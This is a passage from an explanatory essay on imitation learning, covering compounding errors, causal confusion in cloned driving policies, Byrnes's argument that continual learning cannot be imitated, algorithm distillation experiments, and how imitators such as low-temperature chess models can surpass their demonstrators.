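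Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system is unstable without control, no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can prevent errors from growing exponentially in every case, so the recordings have to change. Zhang and colleagues add random disturbances to the demonstrator's actions while recording, so the recordings include small deviations and the demonstrator's responses to them. Pomerleau's shifted road images served much the same purpose. In simulations of a running animal and a humanoid robot, adding disturbances worked about as well as repeatedly questioning the demonstrator, or better. Zhang and colleagues also prove that repeated questioning is unnecessary if the demonstrator's own control keeps the system stable.

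These results describe the worst case. Walker2d also has continuous actions, but Foster and colleagues saw no such growth there over 500 steps. A model that copies a person's typing would mostly avoid the problem, but one that copies how they steer a bicycle might not.

### LeCun's argument about generated text

In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that programs that write one token at a time become less reliable as their answers get longer. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers, and nothing can bring it back, an answer of n tokens is acceptable with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is 0.001, this probability is 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens and 0.005 per cent for 10,000. Rohatgi and colleagues cite LeCun among those who have suggested that compounding errors are a fundamental limitation.

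The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that mistakes are permanent. That is true in the bracket task, where one wrong closing bracket makes the whole string invalid. In most writing, an author can acknowledge a mistake in the next sentence. Suppose a model that has made a mistake corrects it with probability 0.01 at each token. It will then spend about 9 per cent of a long text in error, however long the text is. It is less certain that base models learn to do this, because finished texts seldom show their authors' corrections. Training a model on its own outputs gives it more practice at correcting mistakes.

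LeCun's formula also treats e as a constant. Foster and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the probability of any departure from the demonstrator depends on the number of recorded episodes and not on their length, so e must be lower for longer texts. Those conditions do not hold for ordinary text, because human authors are not deterministic and no model represents them exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues' results apply to a more realistic case and give LeCun some support. When e × n is small, his formula puts the probability of failure at about e × n, which grows in proportion to length, and their theory allows error to grow at that rate too.

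However, their theory shows that errors can grow exponentially in particular problems, not that they do so in every generated text. The exponential growth found for steering does not carry over to tokens, because a model can match a token exactly. LeCun was right that small errors can make long answers unreliable, but that does not mean they always will.

### Mistaking an effect for a cause

When the world changes, an imitator's behaviour depends on which features of the recorded situations its policy relies on. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two cloned drivers. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both clones predict the recorded driver well, but on the road only the one that can't see the dashboard drives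 well. The other has learned to brake when the light is on. Since the light only comes on once the car is braking, this clone doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, and most later papers call it causal confusion. Unlike in the case of the passenger's unrecorded request, the record here contains the true cause, the pedestrian, but it also contains an effect of braking that predicts the next action very well. The cause and the effect nearly always appear together in the recordings, but not once the imitator takes over or the surroundings change.

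To test this, de Haan and colleagues showed some clones the demonstrator's previous action. In the Atari game Pong, for example, the action appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. Clones that could see the number predicted held-out recordings better than those that could not, but scored fewer points when they played. De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving experiment in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A clone that received the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator better than one that did not, but it drove little more than half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

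Their remedy is to learn many policies together, each of which may use only some of the available features, and then find out which one relies on the features that cause the demonstrator's actions. They do this either by running the policies on the task and comparing their rewards, or by asking the demonstrator what to do in situations where the policies disagree. The second method took far fewer questions than DAgger. But both methods need new data, either the results of new actions or new answers from the demonstrator, which a fixed record cannot supply.

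Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found the same problem in a realistic driving simulator. The demonstrator was a program that was given the exact positions of all cars and pedestrians, while the clone had only a camera image, its own speed and directions such as "turn left". A trip counted as a success if the clone reached its destination in time without a collision.

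| Traffic | Success in the training town and weather | Success in a new town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% |

The clone could follow an unfamiliar road but coped much less well with other road users, who seldom repeat a recorded situation exactly. More data did not fix this. Codevilla and colleagues trained clones on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and those trained on 10 hours did best in most conditions. The extra hours were mostly more ordinary driving.

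Larger records also made one form of causal confusion worse, increasing the share of trips on which the clone stopped and never set off again. A car waiting at a red light is nearly always still waiting a moment later, so the clone learned that a stationary car should stay where it is. Training the network to also estimate the car's speed from the image reduced the problem but did not remove it. Chance also had a large effect. Of two networks trained on the same record and differing only in the random numbers used in training, one had more collisions and the other kept stopping for no reason.

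### Whether larger models and datasets help

Those clones were small by current standards. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026), Yue, Salia and colleagues trained models with up to 1.2 billion parameters on human gameplay from a collection of more than 8,300 hours. They first showed in a small artificial problem that, for some kinds of causal reasoning, more data and a deeper network make policies rely more on the true causes. They then found similar trends in the large models, and their best model played several 3D games at a level competitive with people.

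The brake light example suggests why a larger network and more data might help. Suppose the light comes on a tenth of a second after the driver starts to brake, and the camera takes ten pictures a second. During a three-second stop, a policy that brakes whenever the light is on gets 29 of the 30 pictures right and misses the one in which braking begins. A small network may never correct that last error. A larger one with many more examples can reduce its loss further by learning what comes before the light, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. But if a sensor switched the light on just before the driver pressed the pedal, the light would predict the driver's braking in every picture. Learning about the pedestrian would then not reduce the network's loss, even with more data of the same kind.

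In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a real example of a problem that more data cannot remove. They keep the weights of a large robot model fixed and add a small network that learns to correct it. When the robot is about to go wrong, a human operator takes over, and the small network learns the difference between the operator's movement and the one the robot had planned. If the robot plans to move 5 millimetres and the operator moves 3, the network's target is −2 millimetres.

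Guo and colleagues prove that if the small network is shown the planned movement, its task becomes identical to cloning the operator from scratch. The network can subtract the 5 it has been shown, which is trivial to learn, but it must then predict the operator's 3 from the camera images, and it ends up discarding the large model's skill. A large enough network with unlimited data could learn to do the operator's job this way, but a small one with a few hours of corrections cannot. When Guo and colleagues hid the planned movement, two hours of human data raised a robot's success at inserting a plug into a socket from 10 per cent to 53 per cent, so withholding information helped the learner, as it did with the covered dashboard.

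Guo and colleagues regard causal confusion as a "standing hazard" of imitation learning. They cite work showing that some large robot models that take written instructions associate movements with the camera's position and ignore the instruction, and that many behave much the same when the wording changes. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) tested several imitation methods on simulated tasks in which hidden factors influence the recorded behaviour. When those factors changed after training, the success rate of every method that used all the available observations fell to near zero. Versions that used causal analysis to select their observations kept much more of their performance, although causal behavioural cloning got considerably worse as the tasks became longer and more complicated. The tasks were built to contain such hidden factors, so these figures do not show how often the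 problem arises in practice.

Large records can also make a new situation easier to learn. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) cloned play from many video games, then trained the model further on games it had not seen. Its success rate was up to 52 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained only on the new games. This is good evidence that skills carry over between games, but it does not show that the model could play a new game without further training. On present evidence, a larger record reduces causal confusion when it contains enough cases in which the true cause or the misleading clue appears without the other, but adding data does not help if the record still contains no such cases.

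### What people do in new situations

A driver who finds the road to the station flooded can work out what to do even if she has never seen anyone deal with a flood. She knows where she wants to go, and she can judge that deep water would stop the engine. She might try another road, find that it leads away from the town, and turn back. Because she has a goal, she can recognise when an attempt has failed, and she learns something from each one.

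Behavioural cloning gives a model neither of these directly. The cloned car that stopped and never set off again needed only a touch of the accelerator to get moving. A human driver would soon have noticed that they were stuck. The clone's training had penalised it only for predicting the wrong next action, so being stuck did not count as a failure.

In a situation outside the recording, a clone can draw on its network's tendency to treat similar situations alike and on whatever the record shows about how people deal with surprises. Those examples can help a lot. If the record includes hundreds of detours around roadworks, accidents and fallen trees, the clone may need to represent where each driver was heading to predict the turns they took. It might then also find a way round a flood. If the drivers sometimes tried a road and turned back, the clone could learn to do that too, since its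 own last few attempts are part of the history it responds to. Whether it could build lasting skills from such attempts is a question about learning during use.

A clone's goals and experiments are therefore copies of recorded ones, and they should work best when the new problem resembles one that somebody solved in the recordings. The 1992 flight simulator clones had very little to copy, because the pilots flew the same route every time. A language model has much more to copy, because its training text describes floods, detours and many other difficulties.

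Guo and colleagues rely on a human operator to recognise when something is going wrong. The operator watches the robot, notices that the plug is about to miss the socket and shows the robot the right movement. The small network can then use the correction in later attempts.

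## Whether the ability to learn can be copied

Researchers use the term "continual learning" for lasting gains in knowledge and skill that build on earlier ones. A driver who meets floods every winter, for example, gets better at dealing with them from year to year. An imitator that matched her present skill but never improved would lack part of what general intelligence requires. A long enough record of human behaviour does include continual learning, since the same person may struggle with fractions at ten and teach calculus at thirty. In March 2026, Steven Byrnes argued in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that a model trained on such a record would pick up what the person had learned but not the ability to go on learning.

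### A network that watches another network learn

The demonstrator in Byrnes's main example is a deep Q network, a program that learns to play Atari games by reinforcement learning. For each possible move, the network estimates Q, the total reward that will follow from it. After making a move, it corrects the estimate:

new Q = old Q + α × (r + γ × best next Q − old Q)

Here r is the reward the move just earned, γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction. If the old estimate was 2, the move earned 1 point, and the best next move is now estimated at 3, the new estimate with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1 is 2.17. The program makes this correction by changing the network's weights, which also shifts its estimates for similar screens. It starts with random weights and may play very well after a million such steps.

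Byrnes then imagines a second network, a transformer, which is the type of network behind most language models. Engineers train it by behavioural cloning to predict every move the first network made, from the random ones at the start to the skilled play at the end. They then freeze the second network's weights and have it play the game Breakout.

Byrnes accepts that the transformer may match the skill the demonstrator had reached. But if the demonstrator kept running for another ten million moves, it might find strategies that appear nowhere in the record. It could also master a different game. Byrnes thinks the frozen transformer would do neither.

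Byrnes's reason is that the transformer would have to simulate the demonstrator's learning algorithm after its own had stopped. The demonstrator learns by changing its weights, and it calculates each change from the weights that the previous one produced. The transformer's weights no longer change, so it would need to keep a working copy of the demonstrator's weights in its activations, the temporary numbers it calculates as it reads, and update that copy correctly millions of times. He thinks the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will do after millions of steps is to run it.

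Byrnes concedes that Solomonoff induction would succeed at all of this, because the programs it considers include the deep Q network together with its correction rule. Training a transformer searches only the functions a transformer can compute for the one that best predicts the record. Searching among learning algorithms as well would mean running a great many of them at full size. He estimates that even ambitious published searches of this kind cover a space of only about 100 bits, far less information than a learning algorithm's source code contains.

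Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. A language model can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, and also Joe after a month of studying introductory category theory, because plenty of text shows how people who know some category theory write. Byrnes doubts that it can imitate Joe's learning process, at least in a way that would carry over to someone who spends years building a field that nobody has written about. He does not conclude that language models are unintelligent, or that they could never become superintelligent.

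### How much learning fits into fixed weights

A network with frozen weights can still learn a little. If someone tells a language model the meaning of an invented word, the model can use the word in its next sentence. This change in behaviour, caused by what the model has just read, is called in-context learning.

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that in-context learning can work in the same way as ordinary training. Suppose the context contains N pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the model has to predict y for a new x. One could fit the rule y = wx by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts w a little in the direction that reduces the error. Starting from w = 0, one step on half the average squared error gives w = (η/N) × Σ yᵢxᵢ, where η sets the size of the step. The prediction for the new x is then:

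(η/N) × Σ yᵢ × (xᵢ × x)

A simple form of attention, the operation that lets a transformer's layers draw on earlier tokens, can calculate exactly this. It compares the new input with each earlier input and adds up the earlier outputs, weighted by how well the inputs match. Each further layer can take another step. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.2, the first three layers would give w the values 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching the correct value of 2. Von Oswald and colleagues also found that simplified transformers trained on such problems behaved much like this construction.

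Byrnes accepts the result but takes it to show how little a frozen network can do. A transformer with 100 layers can fit about 100 such steps, compared with the deep Q network's million.

However, the task can be easier than the number of steps suggests. A million steps of gradient descent on the pairs above would end at w = 2, but a short formula gives the same answer directly. Likewise, a transformer that already represents balls, paddles and bricks does not have to repeat the steps the demonstrator's network took to learn them. Byrnes's objection is strongest when each new idea depends on the previous one and the model has no shortcut to the last.

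### A model that has never met a matrix

Byrnes proposes a test for such cases. Engineers would remove linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) and everything that depends on it from a body of text, then train a language model on what remains. They would then put linear algebra textbooks into the model's context and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer. A person new to the subject could make progress after weeks or months of study, but Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

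Understanding a sentence about eigenvectors requires understanding multiplication by a matrix, which requires knowing what a matrix is. A transformer handles each token in one pass through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use what lower layers computed about earlier tokens, but not what higher layers computed. If understanding eigenvectors from scratch takes more steps than there are layers, with each step depending on the one before, a single pass cannot complete them. People avoid this limit because studying changes their brains, so a page that baffled them in the first week is easy by the fourth.

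Nobody had run this test when Byrnes proposed it, and his other evidence is indirect. He notes that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and that language models tend to fail on large private programs full of unusual, interconnected parts. He also relies on mathematicians' view that models had not produced useful new concepts, a view that needs checking against the proofs AI has found since. For a fair test, engineers could train a second copy of the model on the same textbooks, changing its weights, and compare the two. If that copy failed too, the cause might be that a few books contain too few examples for a network to learn from, whether in its context or in its weights.

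Commenters on the post replied that a language model can write as well as read. Each token that comes out of the top layer goes back in at the bottom layer for the next pass. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens of notes can therefore run up to a million layers of calculation in sequence, so the limit on a single pass no longer applies. It could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation, and read it when it gets to eigenvectors.

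Byrnes answers that the notes are only like extra textbook pages. The model's weights don't change, so on every pass it has to make sense of the notes again and produce a useful token within that same pass. A student who received finished notes from her future self would still need weeks to learn the material.

One commenter disputed the idea that the model starts afresh each time. As a transformer reads, it stores some of each layer's results for every token, and later tokens draw on them. The results stored at the end of a good explanation might represent the idea of a matrix well enough for later passes to use directly. These stored results would then serve the same purpose as changed weights in a person.

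Another commenter raised a difficulty with this reply. The results stored at a low layer have passed through only a few layers. Conclusions the model reaches in its later layers can return to the first layers only as tokens, and if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each one carries at most 17 bits. That is a narrow channel, although people who learn linear algebra from a book also receive it as a string of symbols. The disagreement is over whether a model's first few layers could unpack these tokens quickly enough for the remaining layers to build on them.

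The commenter who defended stored activations agreed that current models are bad at this. He doubted that learning to predict text would build the necessary machinery, but thought reinforcement learning might. If the commenter is right, Byrnes would be right about imitation in practice. But it would count against Byrnes's broader claim in the discussion that no training method can give a frozen network the ability to learn continually.

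### Networks that carry a state forward

Other commenters objected that the limit on serial steps comes from the transformer, not from imitation. A recurrent network carries a set of numbers, its state, from each step to the next and revises it every time, with no fixed limit on the number of revisions. With a large enough state, a recurrent imitator could in principle store the demonstrator's weights there and correct them after every move. It might learn to do this without seeing millions of steps, since a deep Q network applies the same short rule at each one.

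One commenter tried this on a very small scale, training a recurrent network to imitate UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard rule for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. UCB scores each machine by its average payout plus a bonus that shrinks the more often that machine has been tried, then plays the machine with the highest score. The network was trained on runs of 50 choices, and the commenter reported that it kept learning properly up to the hundredth. An imitator can therefore continue a learning process beyond the length of the runs it was trained on, at least when that process is simple. With ten machines, UCB stores only ten averages and ten counts, whereas a deep Q network adjusts hundreds of thousands of weights.

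Byrnes grants that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its state could in principle imitate another network's weight changes. He believes that training would never find such a solution for a learner with any real generality, and that if it did, the copy would be many orders of magnitude slower than the original. The argument about serial steps does not prove this. For recurrent networks, his claim is therefore a forecast about what engineers will manage to train, although his title uses the word "can't".

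### Imitating recorded learning

Four years earlier, Laskin, Wang and colleagues had begun testing something close to Byrnes's example. Their paper, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), describes a transformer trained to imitate the learning histories of reinforcement learning algorithms. One of their tasks, Dark Room, is a nine-by-nine grid with a hidden goal. The player knows only its own position, gets 20 moves per episode, and earns a reward whenever it reaches the goal. The researchers ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on this task with many different goals and recorded everything it did as it improved. They then trained the transformer with log loss to predict each move from the preceding moves and rewards, including those from earlier episodes.

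The transformer then played with frozen weights and an initially empty history. It explored, found the goal and collected more reward in later episodes. A transformer trained only on expert play generally failed to improve. Near-optimal learning also required a context of two to four episodes. A context that covers only part of one episode contains no earlier attempts, so the model cannot use it to work out how the demonstrator is changing.

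Laskin and colleagues found that their imitator needed less experience than the algorithm it had copied. They could make the imitator learn faster still by keeping only every tenth episode of the algorithm's training history, so that the algorithm appeared to improve more quickly. But the algorithm reached a slightly higher final score. It had also trained until its play was about as good as the game allows, which left the imitator little room to do better. The experiment therefore could not show whether the imitator would have kept improving after the algorithm had stopped.

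*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper* points out that the tasks in Dark Room differ only in where the goal is. After an episode that ends in a reward, the player can go back to the same square. A model that had learned to wander until it found the reward, and then to return there, would produce much the same results without having copied a general learning algorithm. This would also explain why imitating experts failed. Every episode in the experts' records ends in a reward, so the model never sees what to do after an episode without one.

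Another of Laskin and colleagues' experiments is stronger evidence that the ability to learn can be copied. The demonstrator was UCB, which chose among ten slot machines. In training, the odd-numbered machines were better 95 per cent of the time, and in the test the even-numbered ones were. The imitator still did nearly as well as UCB, so it had learned to respond to payouts and not just to favour certain machines. It had copied a method of learning, though one that works only for choosing among a few fixed options.

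In *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) derive what the best possible imitator of such histories would do:

π(a | x) = Σ P(M | x) × P(a | x, M)

The sum runs over the possible tasks M. The first factor is the probability of each task given the history x, and the second is the probability that the demonstrator would take action a at this point in that task. The imitator in effect works out which task it is facing and then acts as its demonstrator would after the same history. It therefore copies the demonstrator's slowness and blind spots along with its progress. The tasks in the sum are the kinds found in the training data, so the formula can't be used to predict how the imitator would play a wholly different game.

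### From recognising tasks to learning them

Whether a network recognises a familiar task or learns a new one may depend on how many tasks it trained on. Louis Kirsch studied this in work collected in his thesis *Automating AI Research* (2025). He showed a transformer a series of labelled pictures and trained it to predict the label of the next. He created millions of tasks by scrambling the pictures and shuffling their labels. After training, he froze the transformer, so it had to learn from its context alone. It had not been trained to imitate a learner, since its targets were the correct labels.

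When trained on few tasks, the transformer memorised them. With more, it learned to identify which of the known tasks it was facing, and improved within a series only on those. With a very large number, it began to learn tasks unlike any in training. After 99 labelled examples from a new set of clothing pictures, it classified the next one correctly 62 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for a network trained on those examples by ordinary gradient descent. On a set of small colour photographs, the figures were only 19 and 15 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The size of the memory available while reading predicted success much better than the number of weights did, which fits Byrnes's point that whatever a frozen network learns must be held in its activations.

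In *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* (2023), Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues applied the same idea to learning histories. They recorded PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, as it learned to control a simulated four-legged robot. They then scrambled the robot's sensor readings and motor commands in many ways, so that no single set of movements would work. They also trained the transformer to predict the actions of later, better versions of the PPO agent, which made it learn faster than PPO had.

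With practice, the resulting imitator could improve at controlling other simulated machines, including a reaching arm and a pole balanced on a cart. This is the best evidence in this group of experiments that an imitator can transfer a learning ability to a different kind of task. But according to Kirsch, it tended to learn faster than PPO at first and then level off at a much lower score. The scrambling was also essential, since a transformer trained on an unscrambled robot running in one direction could not learn to run in the other.

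A commenter on Byrnes's post cited a graph from this work as evidence that the imitator had surpassed its demonstrator. The graph covered about 30 episodes, in which PPO barely improved while the imitator did very well. Byrnes replied that the imitator had probably trained on later parts of PPO's history, when PPO played much better, and the commenter conceded the point. Similarly, someone who watches a friend take an hour to find a monster's weak spot can then kill the monster in five minutes without having learned how to find weak spots.

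Byrnes suggested an experiment to test whether an imitator had copied the demonstrator's learning process or only what the demonstrator knew. Researchers would cut off every recorded history well before the demonstrator reached its best play, train the imitator on what was left, and let it run for much longer than the histories lasted. If it had copied the learning process, its score should keep rising past anything in the data, roughly as the demonstrator's did in the held-back part of the record; otherwise, it should level off near the demonstrator's score at the cut.

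### Larger sets of tasks and longer memories

Later projects have increased the number of tasks. *XLand-100B* contains complete learning histories for nearly 30,000 tasks in a simulated grid world, with 2.5 billion episodes in all. Wang, Shao and colleagues went further with OmniRL, described in *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (2025). They used a program to generate tasks at random, each with its own rules about which situation follows which action and what earns a reward.

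Wang and colleagues call plain distillation of learning histories ineffective, and instead combined several kinds of policy in OmniRL's training data. The trained model could adapt to unseen games with its weights fixed. A commenter who cited OmniRL against Byrnes acknowledged that it did not outperform competent PPO agents trained on each game separately. The model is also limited to tasks with discrete situations and actions, as *ICR-RL* (2025) notes. OmniRL is evidence that a frozen network can learn new tasks within a broad family, but not that it can exceed the best play ordinary learning would reach.

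*Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) replaced the imitator's transformer with Mamba, a network that carries a state forward from step to step and so can handle much longer histories. Byrnes objected that none of the learning curves in the paper's main graph shows the imitator doing better than the play already in its context.

Ma and colleagues kept a transformer but added a second one that repeatedly compresses older experience into a small, fixed set of numbers. They tested it on slot machines, interrupting each run halfway with random moves that earned nothing. An ordinary imitator with a context of the same length lost the first half and had to explore again. The model with compressed memory was trained on interruptions of 50 steps, and it still matched UCB when they lasted 200. The memory let the model imitate its demonstrator for longer, but its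 score on a harder task, finding a hidden key and then a hidden door, was still limited by the poor performance of the algorithm it had copied.

The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) warns that if the recorded tasks never changed, an imitator may learn to keep relying on whatever earned rewards in the past. It recommends keeping the parts of a history that show when old experience stopped being valid, even if the scores there are low.

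No imitator in these experiments improved well beyond the best performance in its data. Most of the experiments were not designed to test for this, because their demonstrators had already learned about as much as they could or because the tasks allowed little further progress. Byrnes considers the absence of such a result significant, arguing that anyone who saw an imitator invent a better strategy than its demonstrator's would have made it the centre of the paper. His argument is a reasonable basis for doubt, but running the experiment he proposes would provide much stronger evidence.

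### How much of human learning a record contains

A record of human behaviour is a much worse source for copying the ability to learn than any of these collections. Laskin and colleagues trained their imitator on every move and reward, in order, from thousands of attempts at similar tasks. A person learns calculus once, and the record would miss much of the work because it happens in silent thought. Any reward may be a feeling of having understood, which the record would also miss.

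Text adds a further problem because a language model is usually trained on an author's work as separate documents, mixed in with everyone else's. The training data may include someone's clumsy early essays and their expert later ones, but in no particular order and without the years of practice between them. Predicting each document requires inferring how skilled the author was when they wrote it, but not how they improved. Laskin and colleagues found that their model learned to improve only when its context spanned several episodes. For a human career, the equivalent would be a context covering years.

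Text contains a lot about how to study. People ask for help on forums, try simpler examples, notice that an answer is absurd and look for the mistake. Because these habits appear within single documents, a base model can pick them up and use them on an unfamiliar problem. They help it reach a particular answer, but the gain lasts only if the model retains what it learned.

### Notes instead of new weights

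The simplest way for a model to keep what it learns is to write it down. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that long contexts and good notes can replace weight changes for most practical purposes. It describes a hypothetical model with a million-token context that reserves half for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes for each, the other half will last 50 days. By then, the developer may have released a better model, which can take over and compress the notes. More detailed documentation stays on disk for the model to look up.

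This would work well for facts about an employer or a project, and many AI products already do something similar. The post concedes that intelligence would improve only when the developer changes the weights for a new model. Byrnes would add that notes help only a reader who already has the concepts. He imagines giving a man from 30,000 BC a database of everything known about lasers and asking him to design a cheaper laser sensor. The facts would be useless to him until he had spent years learning what their terms meant.

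*What are the real problems of continual learning?* identifies a similar weakness in current models. For decades, researchers worried mainly that training a network on something new would make it forget what it already knew. The post argues that large pretrained models suffer much less from this, and that their greater weakness is cumulative learning, in which earlier knowledge helps with later learning. For example, a mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. Language models can often learn a new task from their context, but there is no general method for making that knowledge available afterwards. The post leaves open whether combining notes, retrieval and occasional retraining would be enough.

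Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, propose dividing the work between the two kinds of learning. A model would use its context and a long-term memory to adapt quickly. At intervals, when no new input was arriving, it would replay what it had stored and train the useful part into its weights. They argue that context alone is not enough, because performance falls as contexts grow longer and a frozen model cannot adapt to fundamental changes in its surroundings, and that relying only on frequent weight changes risks forgetting. They have not yet tested the proposal as a whole, but it suggests a rough division in which notes hold particular facts and recent events, and new weights hold skills and concepts that later learning will build on.

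### Adding a learning procedure to a copy

A system like this could start as an imitator of people and then go on learning. That would not refute Byrnes, because the learning would come from a procedure, written by engineers, that chooses experiences and changes the weights. He says that a model which trained itself on its own output would count as a real continual learner in his argument. He doubts that such a model could come up with useful new concepts and train them into its weights, but this is a separate claim, and he gives less argument for it.

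Even a small addition to cloning can make the difference. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, started from records of demonstrators who played badly. Imitating those records would reproduce the bad play, so they first trained a network to estimate each action's advantage, A, meaning how much better it was than what the demonstrator usually achieved in that situation. They then multiplied the log loss on each action by a weight:

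exp(A/η)

A smaller η favours the better actions more strongly. Suppose a demonstrator picks an option worth 1 point 20 per cent of the time, and one worth nothing the rest of the time. The average is 0.2 points, so the advantages are 0.8 and −0.2. With η = 0.5, the weights are about 4.95 and 0.67, and the policy that minimises the weighted loss picks the better option 65 per cent of the time instead of 20. On slot machine problems, models trained this way matched the best known algorithms. The improvement came from the estimate of which actions were good, and a record without rewards would not have supplied that estimate.

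The added procedure does not have to change any weights. *ICR-RL* turns reinforcement learning into a series of predictions of one number from others, made by a general model that was never trained on games. The surrounding method determines what the model predicts. The system as a whole learns, but the model's weights stay frozen, so examining them alone would not reveal the learning.

Engineers can also train a network directly for the ability to learn. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trained a language model this way by having it play the same game several times in a row and rewarding its total score, so that exploring in the first attempt could raise its score in later ones. The model trained on games such as Minesweeper and blackjack and could then learn others, including Mastermind and mazes, with its weights frozen. A fairly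 small model, Qwen3-14B, matched GPT-5.2 on the new games. These games are short, and learning them is much simpler than learning linear algebra. But the model was first trained to imitate human text, and it became much better at learning from its own attempts only after it was rewarded for learning, which cloning does not do.

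## Whether an imitator can surpass the people it copies

A perfect copy of a chess player would play exactly as well as the player, and the log loss penalises a model whenever it fails to predict a person's blunder. Even so, an imitator can surpass the people it copies by working faster or in many copies, leaving out their occasional mistakes, or combining skills that no single person has. It may not be able to discover something that none of them knew.

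### Speed and numbers

An imitator can work faster than its demonstrator. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, explains that many demonstrators are themselves programs, often too slow or memory-intensive to use in real time, so engineers train imitators to make similar decisions quickly. A scheduling program might search for an hour for a good order of jobs, while a network trained on its schedules could propose one almost immediately. The survey adds that such an imitator can handle problems far larger than the original program could manage in practice. Its answers to those problems are new, even though it learned how to find them from smaller ones.

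If the demonstrator is human, much of the gain would come from running many copies, as in Cohen's plan for the household at a keyboard. Suppose a mathematician has a 1 in 100 chance of proving a theorem in a week, and 1,000 copies of her each try independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996 per cent. If her chance were 1 in a billion, the copies' combined chance would be only about 1 in a million. Running many copies therefore helps most with problems that the person could solve with some luck.

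The calculation also assumes that someone can pick out the correct proof from a thousand attempts. A computer can check a formal proof, but no comparable check exists for a business plan. The attempts would not be fully independent either, because all the copies share the mathematician's blind spots. Giving each copy a century instead of a week would help only if the copies kept learning as she would.

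### The clean-up effect

A clone can be more consistent than the people it copies, who often perform below their own best. The logs used to build the 1992 flight simulator clones contained many pointless movements, which the pilots made through inconsistency or to correct a lapse of attention. The program that built the decision trees also pruned branches that were based on too few examples or did not improve accuracy. Bain and Sammut think this removed the effects of the stray movements, leaving an autopilot that flew very smoothly. They call this the "clean-up effect" and note that Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie found it in 1990.

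Some of the smoothness had other causes. The autopilot averaged each control's recent settings so that the stick would not jump. The researchers also pruned the rules more and more heavily until the autopilot could no longer control the plane, then kept the simplest rules that still worked. They were therefore choosing among clones by how well they flew, which the training did not measure.

Pruning and voting both work because good actions recur in similar situations, while mistakes are scattered. Suppose three players each pick the better of two moves 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time, more often than any single player. With 11 such players, the figure is about 92 per cent. Voting would gain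 nothing if the players all made the same mistakes. If each were right only 40 per cent of the time, a vote of three would do worse, at about 35 per cent.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

An imitator's output can amount to such a vote without anyone organising it. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) first proves that ordinary sampling is not enough. If all the players face the same positions equally often, the model's policy is the average of theirs, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best player's.

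The result changes if the programmer lowers the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most probable actions. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, then rescales them to add up to 1. If a model gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always plays the first move, the one people in the record chose most often.

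How much it helps to take the most common move depends on why people make mistakes. If each of three players always repeats their own move in a given position, it gives the 78.4 per cent just calculated. But if each player errs at random, choosing the better move on seven of ten visits to the same position, the model learns a probability of 0.7 for that move and then plays it every time. It could then surpass a demonstrator even if it had copied only that person. Zhang and colleagues prove this for an expert who knows the best answer but sometimes picks at random.

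To test the theory, the researchers trained networks built like language models, with 50 million adjustable numbers, on human games from the chess site Lichess. Each network was trained only on games between players rated below a certain ceiling, and learned to predict the text of the game one character at a time. It received no board, rules or player ratings. The researchers then estimated each network's rating from 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

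At a temperature of 0.001, the chess networks with rating ceilings of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached ratings of around 1,500, but at ordinary temperatures they did not pass their ceilings. The network with the 1,000 ceiling reached about 1,450. By the usual rating formula, a player 450 points stronger than an opponent should take about 93 per cent of the points. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, which fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of about two percentage points per position.

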